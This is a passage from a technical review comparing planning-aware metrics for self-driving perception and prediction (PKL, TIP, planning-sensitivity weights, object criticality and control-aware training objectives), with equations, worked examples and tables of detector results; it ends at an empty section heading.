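TIP is Li and Yang's metric, which compares how a planner values its options, here using PKL's planner. PKL's 87% is partly due to the metric and the target using the same planner's outputs. For the braking controller, PKL achieved 24%, with a confidence interval (1% to 43%) that includes the 12% for random choice. This supports Ivanovic and Pavone's objection to relying on a single planner. But the risk-weighted error, which uses no planner, also did well for one system and much worse for another, so removing the planner from a metric does not make it valid for all planners.

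Both sides have a point, but for different uses. A company choosing a predictor for its own car has good reason to test it with its own planner. A public benchmark has to serve many planners, including some its designers have never seen, so it needs a compromise. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes one that does not rely on a planning cost. A classifier rates how critical a scenario is, and the rating determines whether accuracy or the spread of the predicted paths counts for more. The resulting score correlated more strongly with driving performance than conventional metrics did.

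### A cost learned from human driving

Ivanovic and Pavone use a cost that is a weighted sum of features. They consider it independent of any planner because different planners can minimise the same cost and still arrive at different paths. For nuScenes the cost is

$$c = \theta_1 \ell^2 + \theta_2 \psi^2 + \theta_3 r^2 + \theta_4\, B\big(\min_a d_a\big) + \theta_5 \lVert u \rVert^2 + \theta_6\, B\big(\min_a \bar d_a\big).$$

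Here $\ell$ is the ego vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, $\psi$ the angle between its heading and the lane's, $r$ its distance from its goal, $u$ its controls, and $d_a$ its current distance from agent $a$. The bell-shaped function $B$ is highest at a distance of zero and falls towards zero as the distance grows.

The last term contains the predictions. For each of an agent's $K$ predicted paths, it takes the closest that the agent comes to the ego vehicle over the next three seconds, and then averages these distances using the paths' probabilities $p_k$:

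$$\bar d_a = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \min_{t} \big\lVert \hat{s}_{\text{ego},t} - \hat{s}^{\,k}_{a,t} \big\rVert .$$

The weights $\theta$ come from inverse optimal control, which assumes that drivers are more likely to choose low-cost actions and finds the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. It requires only that no small change would improve a driver's path, not that the path is the best possible. Ivanovic and Pavone used 128 training scenes with a human-driven ego vehicle. They supplied the true positions and futures of the other agents so that no particular detector or predictor could influence the weights.

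| Feature | Learned weight |
|---|---|
| Distance from lane centre, squared | 1.722 |
| Difference from lane heading, squared | 0.562 |
| Distance from goal, squared | 0.000003 |
| Closeness of the nearest agent now | 11.865 |
| Control effort, squared | 1.352 |
| Predicted closeness over the next 3 seconds | 0.241 |

Ivanovic and Pavone attribute the tiny weight on the goal to the large size of squared distances, but even a goal 100 metres away adds only 0.03 to the cost. They read the weight of 11.865 on current closeness to other agents as a strong preference for staying away from them. That weight is 49 times the weight on predicted closeness. The learned cost is therefore far more sensitive to where agents are now than to where they are going, which is awkward for a metric meant to judge predictors.

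To check the cost, they searched for the path that minimises it in each test scene and compared that path with the human driver's. The largest error in a scene averaged 0.585 metres along one axis and 0.661 metres along the other. Without the prediction term, the averages were 0.627 and 0.696 metres, so including predictions reduced the error by about 4 centimetres along each axis.

The match is good, but it is a weak test of the terms that determine planning sensitivity, because a car that follows its lane at a steady speed already has a low cost, and human drivers do this much of the time. Ivanovic and Pavone report no result for a cost without collision terms, which would show how much those terms contribute. The cost does not depend on how a planner minimises it, but it does depend on what the planner is trying to achieve, so a planner with other priorities may react to different agents.

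### Turning sensitivity into a weight

The planning sensitivity $g_a$ of an agent is the size of the gradient of the cost with respect to its position. A planning-informed metric multiplies each agent's ordinary error by a weight $f_a$ that depends on the sensitivities:

$$\text{PI-Metric} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} f_a \cdot \text{Metric}(\hat{s}_a, s_a),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of agents, $\hat{s}_a$ the prediction and $s_a$ the truth. Ivanovic and Pavone suggest two weights, a normalised one and one based on the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one:

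$$f_a^{\text{norm}} = 1 + \frac{g_a}{\sum_{b} g_{b}}, \qquad f_a^{\text{soft}} = 1 + \frac{e^{g_a}}{\sum_{b} e^{g_{b}}}.$$

If three agents have sensitivities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the normalised weights are 1.60, 1.30 and 1.10. The softmax weights are 1.43, 1.32 and 1.26, which are closer together. Doubling all three sensitivities would leave the normalised weights unchanged but spread the softmax weights further apart.

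Both kinds of weight lie between 1 and 2, which limits how much the metric can emphasise an agent. In a scene with 20 agents, only one of which matters to the car, a predictor that reduces its error on that agent by 1 metre lowers the weighted sum by at most 2 metres. If its error on each of the other 19 agents grows by 11 centimetres, its score gets worse overall, even if those agents are all parked cars. However, no agent's error counts for less than it would in the ordinary metric. A minimum weight can also serve as a safeguard when engineers use such weights in training. Ivanovic and Pavone already noted in the first version of their work that the metric is differentiable and could be used in training.

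### The head-on example

Both weights compare agents within a scene, so neither can distinguish between alternative predictions for the same agent. In the head-on simulation, one predicted path veers into the self-driving car's way and the other stays out of it. The scene contains only one other agent, whose share of the total sensitivity is always one, so both predictions get a weight of 2.

Ivanovic and Pavone therefore use a third weight for this example, which compares the sensitivity of the prediction with that of the true future:

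$$f_a = 1 + \max\big(0,\; g_a - g_a^{\text{true}}\big).$$

The cost in the simulation has four terms: the goal, control effort, closeness to the other agent now, and closeness one step ahead. Its weights were learned from 64 runs of an existing collision-avoidance program. The sensitivity is 0.90 for the path that veers towards the car, 0.21 for the one that steers away, and 0.57 for the true future.

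| Prediction | Weight | Weighted ADE | Weighted FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veers into the car's way | 1 + 0.33 = 1.33 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Steers clear | 1 + 0 = 1.00 | 0.075 | 0.150 |

The first prediction's weighted errors are 33% higher than the second's, not "25% higher" as Ivanovic and Pavone report. The second's are 25% lower than the first's. The mistake doesn't affect the ranking.

The true sensitivity was 0.57, so the prediction that steers clear makes the situation look safer than it was, and a planner that relied on it might give the other vehicle too little room. The formula adds no weight for this error, because its maximum sets negative differences to zero and so adds weight only when a prediction is more sensitive than the truth. If the formula used the absolute difference, the prediction that steers clear would get a weight of 1.36 and become the worse of the two. With the current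 formula, a predictor could avoid the extra penalty by always erring away from the ego vehicle. PKL had a similar bias in the crossing example, where it gave a better score to the detector that made the car less cautious.

### Results on nuScenes

Ivanovic and Pavone first added random errors to the true positions of agents and found that sensitivity rose roughly in line with the size of the errors. They conclude that worse detections are more likely to affect planning. But random errors tend to bring at least one agent in a crowded scene closer to the ego vehicle, and the cost depends on the nearest agent. A realistic detector's errors might therefore not raise sensitivity in the same way.

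They then applied the method to MEGVII, the detector that Philion and colleagues had scored with PKL. Ivanovic and Pavone divide the nuScenes matching distance $d$ by one plus the sensitivity:

$$d_a = \frac{d}{1 + g_a}.$$

For an agent with a sensitivity of 1, a limit of 2 metres becomes 1 metre. MEGVII's average precision for cars fell with this change, and the paper concludes that the detector makes errors that are likely to affect planning. But the change can only make the test stricter, so almost any imperfect detector would lose some precision. A fairer test would compare MEGVII's loss with another detector's, or with its own loss when the limit is tightened for the same number of randomly chosen agents.

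The stricter limit also affects only how accurately the detector must place real objects. An object missed completely is an error at any limit, and so is a false object far from any real one. As with PKL, the worst errors that Ivanovic and Pavone found by sensitivity were false objects right next to the ego vehicle, but in their modified average precision these count the same as false objects on a distant pavement.

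Ivanovic and Pavone grouped the prediction errors of Trajectron++, a leading predictor at the time, by how sensitive the planning cost was to each agent. The most likely predicted paths were most accurate for the vehicles with the highest sensitivity. For pedestrians, they evaluated the full set of predicted probabilities, which was about equally accurate at low and high sensitivity and less accurate in between. They find these results encouraging because the predictor does well where prediction matters for planning.

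Another explanation is that sensitive vehicles are easier to predict. They tend to be close to the ego vehicle, where the sensors detect them well, and some may be standing in a queue. Comparing vehicles of similar speed and visibility would help distinguish the two explanations. The experiment also used only one predictor, so it does not show whether a planning-informed metric would rank two predictors differently than ADE does. Ivanovic and Pavone write that their metrics give a better estimate of closed-loop performance, but none of their experiments compares the scores of several predictors with how well a car drives using each one's predictions.

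### What a gradient misses

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in position, but real errors can be several metres. Li and Yang illustrate the problem with a cost of $1/d$ for being at distance $d$ from an object. They multiply the gradient at the true distance by the size of the error and compare the result with the actual change in cost:

| True distance | Detected distance | Gradient × error | Actual change in cost |
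|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.9 m | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| 2 m | 2.5 m | 0.125 | 0.100 |

The gradient ranks the second error as worse, although the first changes the cost more. Ivanovic and Pavone's method differs slightly because it takes the gradient at the predicted or detected position. Here, that would give 0.123 and 0.080, which is the right order. But if the true and detected distances were swapped in both rows, their method would give 0.100 and 0.125, which is the wrong order again.

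The differences in this example are small, but the bell-shaped bump in Ivanovic and Pavone's cost can produce much larger ones. Suppose the bump is $B(d) = e^{-d^2/8}$, which is steepest at 2 metres:

| Predicted distance from the ego vehicle | Collision term $B$ | Steepness of $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.995 | 0.050 |
| 2 m | 0.607 | 0.303 |
| 8 m | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |

If a predictor expects a pedestrian to stay 8 metres away but she walks into the car's path, the error removes almost the entire collision term from the cost. The sensitivity at the predicted position is close to zero, so the metric gives little extra weight to one of the most dangerous errors a predictor can make. The top row shows the opposite case, where the prediction puts an agent almost on top of the ego vehicle. The sensitivity there is a sixth of what it is for a prediction 2 metres away, because the bump is nearly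 flat at its peak.

McAllister and colleagues make the same general criticism, that local sensitivity can mislead when the gradient is noisy or varies greatly across the predicted futures. A simple remedy is to calculate the cost twice, once with the predicted position and once with the true one, and use the difference as the sensitivity. This captures large errors and needs no derivatives. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which Pavone co-wrote, describes a similar method for use while the car is driving, when the truth is unknown. The method compares the risk to the car's motion plan in the perceived scene with the risk in a plausible alternative scene, to decide whether the car needs a safety manoeuvre. In tests on nuPlan, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was twice that of the best baseline.

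### Only the nearest agent has a gradient

Both collision terms in the nuScenes cost take a minimum over agents. If one pedestrian is 3 metres from the ego vehicle and another is 3.1 metres away, moving the second one slightly does not change the minimum, so the gradient with respect to her position is zero, however likely she is to step into the road. For predictions, the gradient can be nonzero only for the agent with the smallest average closest distance $\bar d_a$, and only at the moment of closest approach on each of its predicted paths.

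Since only the nearest agent has any sensitivity, its share of the total is always one. Its normalised weight is therefore 2 and every other agent's is 1, so the metric counts the nearest agent's error twice, whether that agent passes within a metre of the car or 10 metres away.

The softmax weight has the opposite weakness, in that it treats all agents almost equally. The prediction term has a weight of only 0.241, so with the bump used above, its gradient cannot exceed about 0.07. Among 20 agents, the nearest would get a softmax weight of about 1.053 and the others about 1.050.

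Averaging over predicted paths can also hide the agent who matters most. Take the woman at the kerb, who walks on along the sidewalk with probability 0.8 and crosses with probability 0.2. If she walks on, the car passes her at a distance of 4 metres, and if she crosses, their paths meet. Her average closest distance is

$$0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 0 = 3.2 \text{ metres}.$$

A parked car that the ego vehicle will pass at 2.5 metres is nearer by this measure than the woman, so it receives the whole gradient. The normalised metric then gives errors about the parked car twice the weight of errors about the woman, although only she might move into the road.

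Ivanovic and Pavone argue that distance is a poor guide to an agent's importance, because the closest agents are often pedestrians on the sidewalk who do not affect the car. But their formula also selects an agent by distance, although for predictions it uses the expected closest approach instead of the present distance. Their examples of influential agents include a group of pedestrians crossing a street, but the formula as printed would select only one of them at any given moment. In the MEGVII test, it would tighten the limit for only one object per frame. Summing a separate bump for each predicted path of each agent, weighted by the path's probability, would give the whole group a gradient, and the woman would no longer be left out because of the parked car.

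## When a changed plan is harmless and an unchanged plan is dangerous

A detection error can change a car's plan without making it worse, or leave a bad plan just as bad. An evaluation therefore needs to separate three quantities. Plan change, which Philion and colleagues measure with PKL, is the difference between what the planner does with the detector's output and what it does with the true objects. Utility loss, or regret, is how much worse the car drives as a result. Danger is a property of the agent, not the error, and depends on what would happen if the car did not respond to that agent. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) use a similar notion in *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection*. They call it criticality, meaning the need to perceive an object to avoid a safety-critical situation.

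Here harm means that the car drives worse than it could have:

| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan changes** | The detector places a parked van slightly too far to the left. The car passes it on the right instead of the left, at equal cost. | The detector reports a nonexistent car just ahead. The ego vehicle brakes hard on an open road. |
| **Plan stays the same** | The detector reports nonexistent pedestrians on the sidewalk while the ego vehicle waits at a red light. | The detector misses a pedestrian on a crossing. The planner should yield to her, but would have driven on even if it had known she was there. |

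In the missed-pedestrian case, regret is zero under any utility function, because the planner picks the same plan with and without the error. One can see the harm only by comparing that plan with the best plan available. It is fair to blame the planner for this collision, but the detector's error still matters, because even a better planner could not brake for a pedestrian the detector had missed.

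### The objection to PKL

Li and Yang argue that how much an error changes a car's plan is only weakly related to how bad the consequences are, and they illustrate this with drawings of traffic cones. In one drawing, a nonexistent cone sends the car on a long detour. In another, the car moves only slightly to the right but hits a real cone, which is a much worse outcome despite the smaller change of plan. In a third, the car passes between two nonexistent cones on the path it would have taken anyway. The plan is the same, but the planner rates it lower because it runs so close to the cones.

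The example of passing the van on the other side is a stronger objection to measuring the distance between single paths than to PKL as Philion and colleagues designed it. Their version compares the planner's probabilities, which may barely change when an undecided planner switches sides. But Li and Yang's planner returns one path, with Gaussian noise added at each step, so PKL rises sharply when the car switches sides.

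### An error's cost to the planner's preferences

Li and Yang assume a planner that maximises expected utility. Let $s$ be the state of the car's surroundings, $p$ its true distribution, and $q$ the distribution that the detector's output implies. The planner's preference for plan $a$ over plan $b$, given $q$, is

$$\xi_q(a, b) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[U(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[U(s,b)\big].$$

Let $a^*$ be the plan that the planner would choose if it knew the truth. The TIP score is the largest drop in its preference for $a^*$ over any candidate plan:

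$$\text{TIP} = \min_{a}\big[\xi_q(a^*, a) - \xi_p(a^*, a)\big].$$

The candidates are the plans the planner considers when given the true objects and those it considers when given the detected ones. They include $a^*$, for which the difference is zero, so the score is never positive. The figures below leave out the minus sign, so lower is better, as with PKL.

TIP is not the same as regret. If the planner chooses plan $b$ because of the error, then

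$$|\text{TIP}| \;\ge\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_p[U(s,a^*)] - \mathbb{E}_p[U(s,b)]}_{\text{regret}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[U(s,b)] - \mathbb{E}_q[U(s,a^*)]}_{\text{strength of the mistaken preference}} .$$

Neither term can be negative, so TIP is always at least as large as the regret. In the van example, suppose passing on the left has a utility of −1.0, passing on the right has a utility of −1.1, and the error swaps these values. The regret is then 0.1 and TIP is 0.2, however far apart the two paths are.

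The change in preference can also be written as

$$\int \big(q(s) - p(s)\big)\,\big(U(s,a^*) - U(s,a)\big)\,ds ,$$

which has the same form as Farahmand's value-aware loss, with a difference in utility in place of the value function. Li and Yang treat the error $q - p$ as a vector and split it into two perpendicular parts. The planning-critical part points along the difference in utility and accounts for the whole change in preference. The planning-invariant part has no effect on the choice between the two plans.

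In their example, a car 2 metres wide is in the middle of a 6-metre-wide road, with a cone ahead. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the cone is within a metre of the centre line and 0 otherwise, while braking hard always has a utility of −5. The cone is between 2 and 3 metres left of the centre line, but the detector places it between 0 and 1 metre left. Given the cone's true position, the planner prefers driving on by 5, but given the detector's output, it prefers braking by 5. TIP is therefore 10, of which 5 is regret. Measured by squared length, a third of the error is planning-critical and two thirds is planning-invariant.

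If the detector had placed the cone between 2 and 3 metres to the right, it would have been wrong by 5 metres instead of 2, but the whole error would have been planning-invariant. This holds only if the car is choosing between driving on and braking. If it could also pull over to the right, the same error could matter a lot.

TIP can fail to penalise a prediction that misses a pedestrian. Suppose a badly tuned planner gives driving on a utility of −2 when she is on the crossing and 0 when the crossing is empty, while braking has a utility of −3 in both cases. The planner drives on either way. Missing her raises its preference for driving on from 1 to 3, and because TIP counts only drops in preference, the error scores zero, the best possible score. TIP would penalise an error that made this planner stop for her. Li and Yang report that their planner drove 111.3 miles between interventions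 in road tests, which suggests that its choices are not always right either.

### What the utility-based score found

Li and Yang tested TIP on recordings from their company's road tests. The clearest evidence for TIP is a real detection error at low speed. The ego vehicle should have braked gently behind another vehicle, but the detector reported a nonexistent one much closer. The two planned paths barely differed, and PKL was only 0.8. TIP was 115.4, because the planner braked so abruptly that the jerk reached a magnitude of 76.4 m/s³, compared with 0.72 for the correct plan and a typical limit of about 1.

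Other cases that Li and Yang count as serious errors missed by PKL are less convincing. In one real scene, the detector placed an object on top of the ego vehicle. PKL was 0.0 and TIP was 132.4, higher than for the violent braking. In a synthetic scene, nonexistent vehicles on both sides left the car's path almost unchanged, with a PKL of 0.25 and a TIP of 61.7. These errors may well reveal a bad detector, and in a slightly different scene the same error might have changed the plan. But if the car drives as it would have anyway, the error does no harm at that moment.

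One experiment tested the effect of missing a stationary obstacle on two cars that brake differently. For the gentler-braking car, TIP was worst when the obstacle was 30 metres away, where the car could only just have stopped. PKL kept getting worse as the obstacle got closer. TIP is the right measure of how much a detection error changes the outcome, but a closer obstacle is no less dangerous.

Averages over many scenes differed much less. Li and Yang compared three lidar detectors:

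| Detector | NDS (higher is better) | PKL | TIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PillarNeXt, five frames | 0.744 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| Li and Yang's own detector | 0.730 | 8.1 | 10.5 |
| PillarNeXt, one frame | 0.693 | 9.2 | 11.7 |

All three scores give the same order, but they diverged while Li and Yang were training their own detector for 15 passes through the data. NDS tended to keep rising, but PKL and TIP did not improve much after the seventh pass. Li and Yang suggest that stopping early might be better for driving, but they did not test this by driving a car with the different versions of the detector.

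Ten human drivers then compared pairs of scenes, 258 in all, that two metrics ranked in opposite orders. The drivers agreed with TIP rather than NDS 82% of the time, and with TIP rather than PKL 61% of the time. As in the human study of PKL, these figures cover only cases where the metrics disagreed. The drivers were also judging how bad an error looked, which may reflect danger as much as utility loss.

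Li and Yang also applied TIP to PKL's own neural planner, using the output of the MEGVII detector (also known as CBGS). This planner has no utility function, so they used the probability of each path instead. In some scenes the car's best action was to stay still with or without the detector's errors, so TIP was low. PKL was sometimes high in these scenes because the errors reduced the probability of already unlikely positions to almost zero. PKL is therefore not always low when the car is waiting, although waiting did make it low at the traffic light where MEGVII scored best.

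### Object criticality

A measure of danger can do without a planner altogether. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, score each object from its position and velocity relative to the ego vehicle. They assume that both keep their present velocities and calculate how close the object will come and when. Let $d$ be the present distance, $r$ the distance at the closest approach, and $t$ the time until then. Each has a limit beyond which its score is zero:

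$$\kappa_d = \max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d^2}{D^2}\Big),\quad \kappa_r = \max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{r^2}{R^2}\Big),\quad \kappa_t = \max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{t^2}{T^2}\Big).$$

The object's criticality combines the three:

$$\kappa = 1-(1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t).$$

This is not a linear combination, although *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), by the same two researchers, calls it one. If any of the three scores is 1, the criticality is 1 whatever the others are.

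The street with the woman at the kerb shows what follows from this. The car drives at 45 mph, and the limits are 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, one of the settings that Ceccarelli and Montecchi use. All four objects are 50 metres ahead:

| Object | $\kappa_d$ | $\kappa_r$ | $\kappa_t$ | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman walking the same way, 4 m to the side | 0 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.995 |
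| Parked car, 2.5 m to the side | 0 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| Car in the same lane, at the same speed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car in the same lane, 0.1 m/s slower | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The woman and the parked car score almost the same, though only she might step into the road. The last two rows differ by only a tenth of a metre per second but get the lowest and highest possible scores. When the speeds are equal, the time to closest approach is undefined, and Ceccarelli and Montecchi set both $\kappa_r$ and $\kappa_t$ to zero. Time-to-collision, an older measure, has a similar problem. Gamerdinger and colleagues point out that it is infinite for a car just ahead at the same speed, even though the ego vehicle needs to detect that car. They also note that a car on the far side of a motorway guardrail need not be detected, but the guardrail cannot be inferred from positions and speeds alone.

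To score a detector, Ceccarelli and Montecchi weight precision and recall by criticality. Let $\kappa$ be an object's true criticality and $\kappa'$ its criticality according to the detector. Then

$$P = \frac{\sum_{\text{correct}}\kappa}{\sum_{\text{correct}}\kappa' + \sum_{\text{false}}\kappa'}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_{\text{correct}}\kappa'}{\sum_{\text{correct}}\kappa + \sum_{\text{missed}}\kappa},$$

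with both capped at 1. Precision is meant to reflect reliability, because false objects interrupt the drive, and recall is meant to reflect safety. Unlike PKL, these measures distinguish between the two kinds of error. However, an exaggerated criticality can hide a missed object. If two objects each have a true criticality of 0.5, and the detector misses one but gives the other a criticality of 1, the recall is a perfect 1.

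Ceccarelli and Montecchi re-ranked nine detectors on the cars in nuScenes, using 1,500 combinations of limits. The ranking differed from the one given by ordinary average precision for 567 combinations at a matching distance of 0.5 metres, and for 1,425 at 4 metres. Many of these changes were between detectors with nearly equal scores. In one example at 0.5 metres, the detector with the highest average precision scored 0.722 to another's 0.717, but 0.7895 to the other's 0.7903 once criticality was included.

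### Criticality and planning scores compared

*Object criticality for safer navigation* also tested whether criticality can improve a plan. Ceccarelli and Montecchi removed low-criticality detections and passed the rest to PKL's planner. For the lidar detector REG, this cut the mean PKL from 79.0 to 43.8 and the median from 22.7 to 9.0. For the camera-based FCOS3D, the mean fell only slightly, from 4.10 to 4.08.

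They then tried keeping every detection of high criticality, even when the detector's confidence was low. PKL got slightly worse for REG, with a best mean of 81.4 and a best median of 27.3, because many of the extra objects did not exist. But in one scene this rule recovered a bus that the usual confidence threshold had discarded, and the plan moved closer to the one based on the true objects. The researchers conclude that PKL measures distance from a reference plan, not safety.

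A fuller test followed, by Ceccarelli and Montecchi, in *Better and safer autonomous driving with predicted object relevance*. Their new rule demanded more confidence for uncritical objects and less for critical ones:

| Detector | mAP | Criticality-weighted mAP | Mean PKL | Mean PKL with the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 0.32 | 0.41 | 4.10 | 3.97 |
| PGD | 0.35 | 0.40 | 4.78 | 4.62 |
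| PointPillars | 0.35 | 0.43 | 78.33 | 40.14 |
| SECFPN | 0.35 | 0.42 | 65.56 | 37.11 |
| REG | 0.45 | 0.53 | 78.95 | 42.56 |
| SSN | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.49 | 3.25 |

REG and SSN have nearly equal scores on both detection metrics, but REG's mean PKL is more than twenty times as high. Weighting by criticality therefore does not capture how detection errors affect a planner. The improvement in PKL is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the lowest PKL on the same ten scenes they used to report results. Removing uncritical objects also raised the worst-case PKL for some detectors, perhaps because the filter occasionally removed an object that was needed for planning.

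In *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) compared PKL with a combined criticality score frame by frame. The rank correlation across 894 frames was only 0.32. It rose to 0.60 when they removed detected cars and kept only frames with at most four real cars. Adding false objects affected PKL more, while removing objects affected the criticality score more.

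One of their scenes resembles the case of the missed pedestrian. The ego vehicle is turning right at a junction while two cars cross in front of it. When the researchers deleted the nearest car from SSN's output, the criticality-weighted recall fell from 0.998 to 0.720, but PKL improved from 3.67 to 3.31 because the plan was closer to the one based on the true objects. Other errors in SSN's output may have partly cancelled out the missing car, or the planner may have given the car too little weight. In either case, the lower PKL did not mean that SSN could safely miss the car.

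Geometric measures can also fail with pedestrians, who can stop or turn at any moment. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested several on simulated accidents. Time-to-collision found only 3% of the pedestrians labelled critical. The best older measure had an F1 score of 0.39, compared with 0.57 for the paper's new measure, which considers everywhere a pedestrian could walk at 2.8 metres per second and would cover the woman at the kerb. The new measure still found only 45% of the critical pedestrians. These figures depend on the labels, which the researchers derived partly from older criticality measures and partly from a similar calculation of where pedestrians could go.

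### What each measure needs and where it fails

| Measure | What it needs | Cases it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PKL | A planner that gives probabilities | Can penalise passing the van on the other side; can underrate hard braking at low speed; ignores the missed pedestrian |
| TIP | A planner's utility function and candidate plans | Can penalise errors that leave the car's driving unchanged; ignores the missed pedestrian |
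| Object criticality | Positions and velocities | Penalises nonexistent pedestrians near a waiting car; cannot tell whether an error changes the plan or does any harm |

Of the three, only object criticality registers the missed pedestrian, because it does not depend on how the planner would have treated her. For the same reason, it cannot show that the nonexistent pedestrians at the red light are harmless. Rønnestad and colleagues recommend using PKL and criticality together. Using both would at least flag the pedestrian for inspection, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh the two scores when they conflict.

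A more direct solution would be to compare the car's plan with the best available plan, using a utility function that does not come from the planner. This would count the collision with the pedestrian as a loss and passing the van on the other side as harmless. But it would require an agreed formula for good driving, and McAllister and colleagues point out that nobody has one.

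## Training a predictor with weights taken from the planner

McAllister and colleagues need no formula for good driving because they measure how a prediction changes the output of an existing planner. Their control-aware prediction objectives (CAPOs) still train the predictor on likelihood, but weight each agent's share of the training objective by its effect on the ego vehicle's controls. Their poster lists three assumptions that methods of this kind tend to make about the planner: that it is differentiable, stochastic, or a known function. CAPOs require only that the planner be a known function, meaning that it can be run on any set of paths to see what it does.

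### Why not minimise the control error?

Let $\pi(y)$ be the controls that the planner chooses when it expects the agents to follow the paths $y$. The control error is the difference between the controls chosen from the prediction $\hat{y}$ and those chosen from the true futures. The most direct planning-aware objective would minimise its average over the predictor's samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}\sim q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\lVert \pi(\hat{y}) - \pi(y)\rVert_1\big].$$

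The subscript 1 means that the absolute differences in the individual controls are summed. Like regret, this objective does not penalise mistakes that leave the car's behaviour unchanged, but it can be computed without a utility function.

The control error has two weaknesses as a training signal. Most pedestrians never affect the car, so the predictor learns nothing from them about how people walk. The controls also carry little information about which prediction was wrong. Suppose a man crosses 40 metres ahead while the woman beside him stays on the sidewalk. If the predictor swaps the two, a planner that brakes for the nearest crossing point still brakes correctly, so the control error is zero.

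McAllister and colleagues include this objective as a baseline. Their own methods maximise a weighted log-likelihood instead:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log q_\theta(y_n \mid x),$$

where $y_n$ is the path that agent $n$ really took and $w_n$ is the agent's weight. The planner influences only the weight, which each training step treats as a fixed number. The derivatives therefore run through the predictor alone. In the example of the man and the woman, a predictor trained this way would still have to get each person's path right.

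### Weights from a model that imitates the planner

The first method gets its weights from attention, a mechanism in neural networks that sets how much each input contributes to an output. One network forecasts the paths of both the ego vehicle and the other agents:

1. Record the past paths $x$ and future paths $y$ of the ego vehicle and all other agents while the planner drives.
2. Convert each road user's past path into a list of numbers, called an encoding.
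3. Compare the ego vehicle's encoding with everyone's, including its own, and turn the results into shares that add up to one.
4. Forecast the ego vehicle's path from a blend of the encodings in those proportions. Forecast every other agent's path from its own encoding alone.
5. Adjust the part of the network that forecasts the ego vehicle to make its recorded path more likely. Adjust the part that forecasts the other agents in the same way, but multiply each agent's term by its share.

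In the third step, the comparison uses a query matrix $Q$ computed from the ego vehicle's encoding and a key matrix $K$ computed from all the encodings. With $d_k$ as the length of each key, the shares are

$$\alpha = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) = [\alpha_0, \alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_N].$$

The network makes this comparison in several parallel units, called heads, and an agent's weight is its average share across them. For example, if there are two heads and they give a pedestrian shares of 0.4 and 0.2, her weight is 0.3. The ego vehicle's share of itself, $\alpha_0$, indicates how independent its path is of the other agents. The patent application on the method, *Planning-Aware Prediction for Control-Aware Autonomous Driving Modules* (2023), specifies that $\alpha_0$ does not weight the training loss.

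The method relies on attention being the only way the forecast of the ego vehicle can use information about other agents. If the planner brakes for pedestrians who approach the road, the network can imitate it only by attending to them. The network learns this from recordings, so the planner does not have to run during training.

However, attention shares reflect correlations in the recordings and don't measure effects on the controls. A large share need not change the forecast much if the encoding it multiplies contains little relevant information. The shares are also relative, so each of several dangerous pedestrians in a crowd may get a smaller weight than a single harmless one on an empty street. The network computes the shares from past paths only, so it cannot use the fact that a pedestrian's recorded path later led into the road to give that path extra weight.

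### Weights from replacing one path at a time

The second method measures the effect on the controls by running the planner repeatedly on a recorded scene:

1. Run the planner on the paths that all the agents really took, which gives the controls $u = \pi(y)$.
2. Choose an agent $n$ and draw $K$ possible futures for it from the current predictor.
3. Put each sampled future in place of that agent's true path, leave all the other agents on theirs, and run the planner again. The $k$-th sample gives the controls $\hat{u}_n^k$.
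4. Set the agent's weight to the largest change in the controls:

$$w_n = \max_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} \big\lVert u - \hat{u}_n^k \big\rVert_1 .$$

5. Repeat this for every agent, and then adjust the predictor to increase the weighted log-likelihood.

McAllister and colleagues call the weights counterfactual because they depend on what the car would have done if one agent had behaved differently. Computing them takes $NK + 1$ planner runs for each recorded moment, or 201 runs for 20 pedestrians with ten samples each. The samples come from the predictor being trained, so the weights change as it improves. An untrained predictor may predict people moving in all directions, and almost anyone near the car's path will then get a high weight. Later in training, the weight should concentrate on people whose behaviour is still uncertain in ways that affect the car's plan.

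The paper defines the weight inconsistently. Its equations replace one agent's path at a time, as above, but its summary table writes the weight as $\lVert \pi(y) - \pi(\hat{y})\rVert_1$, which would replace every agent's path at once. All the agents in a scene would then share one weight, and the method could no longer favour the pedestrian ahead of the car over the one behind. The equations give the intended meaning, because the poster describes isolating "each pedestrian's individual contributions" and the patent application claims the same one-agent replacement, although the poster's results table repeats the shorthand. The control error in the experiments is a different quantity, and replacing the whole prediction is the correct way to compute it.

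Other researchers use similar comparisons to find which road users matter. *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving* (2023) removes a vehicle from the scene or changes its speed, and checks whether the ego vehicle's path changes. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) instead adds each object alone to an empty road, because if two cars each force a stop, removing one changes nothing.

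### The mean and the maximum

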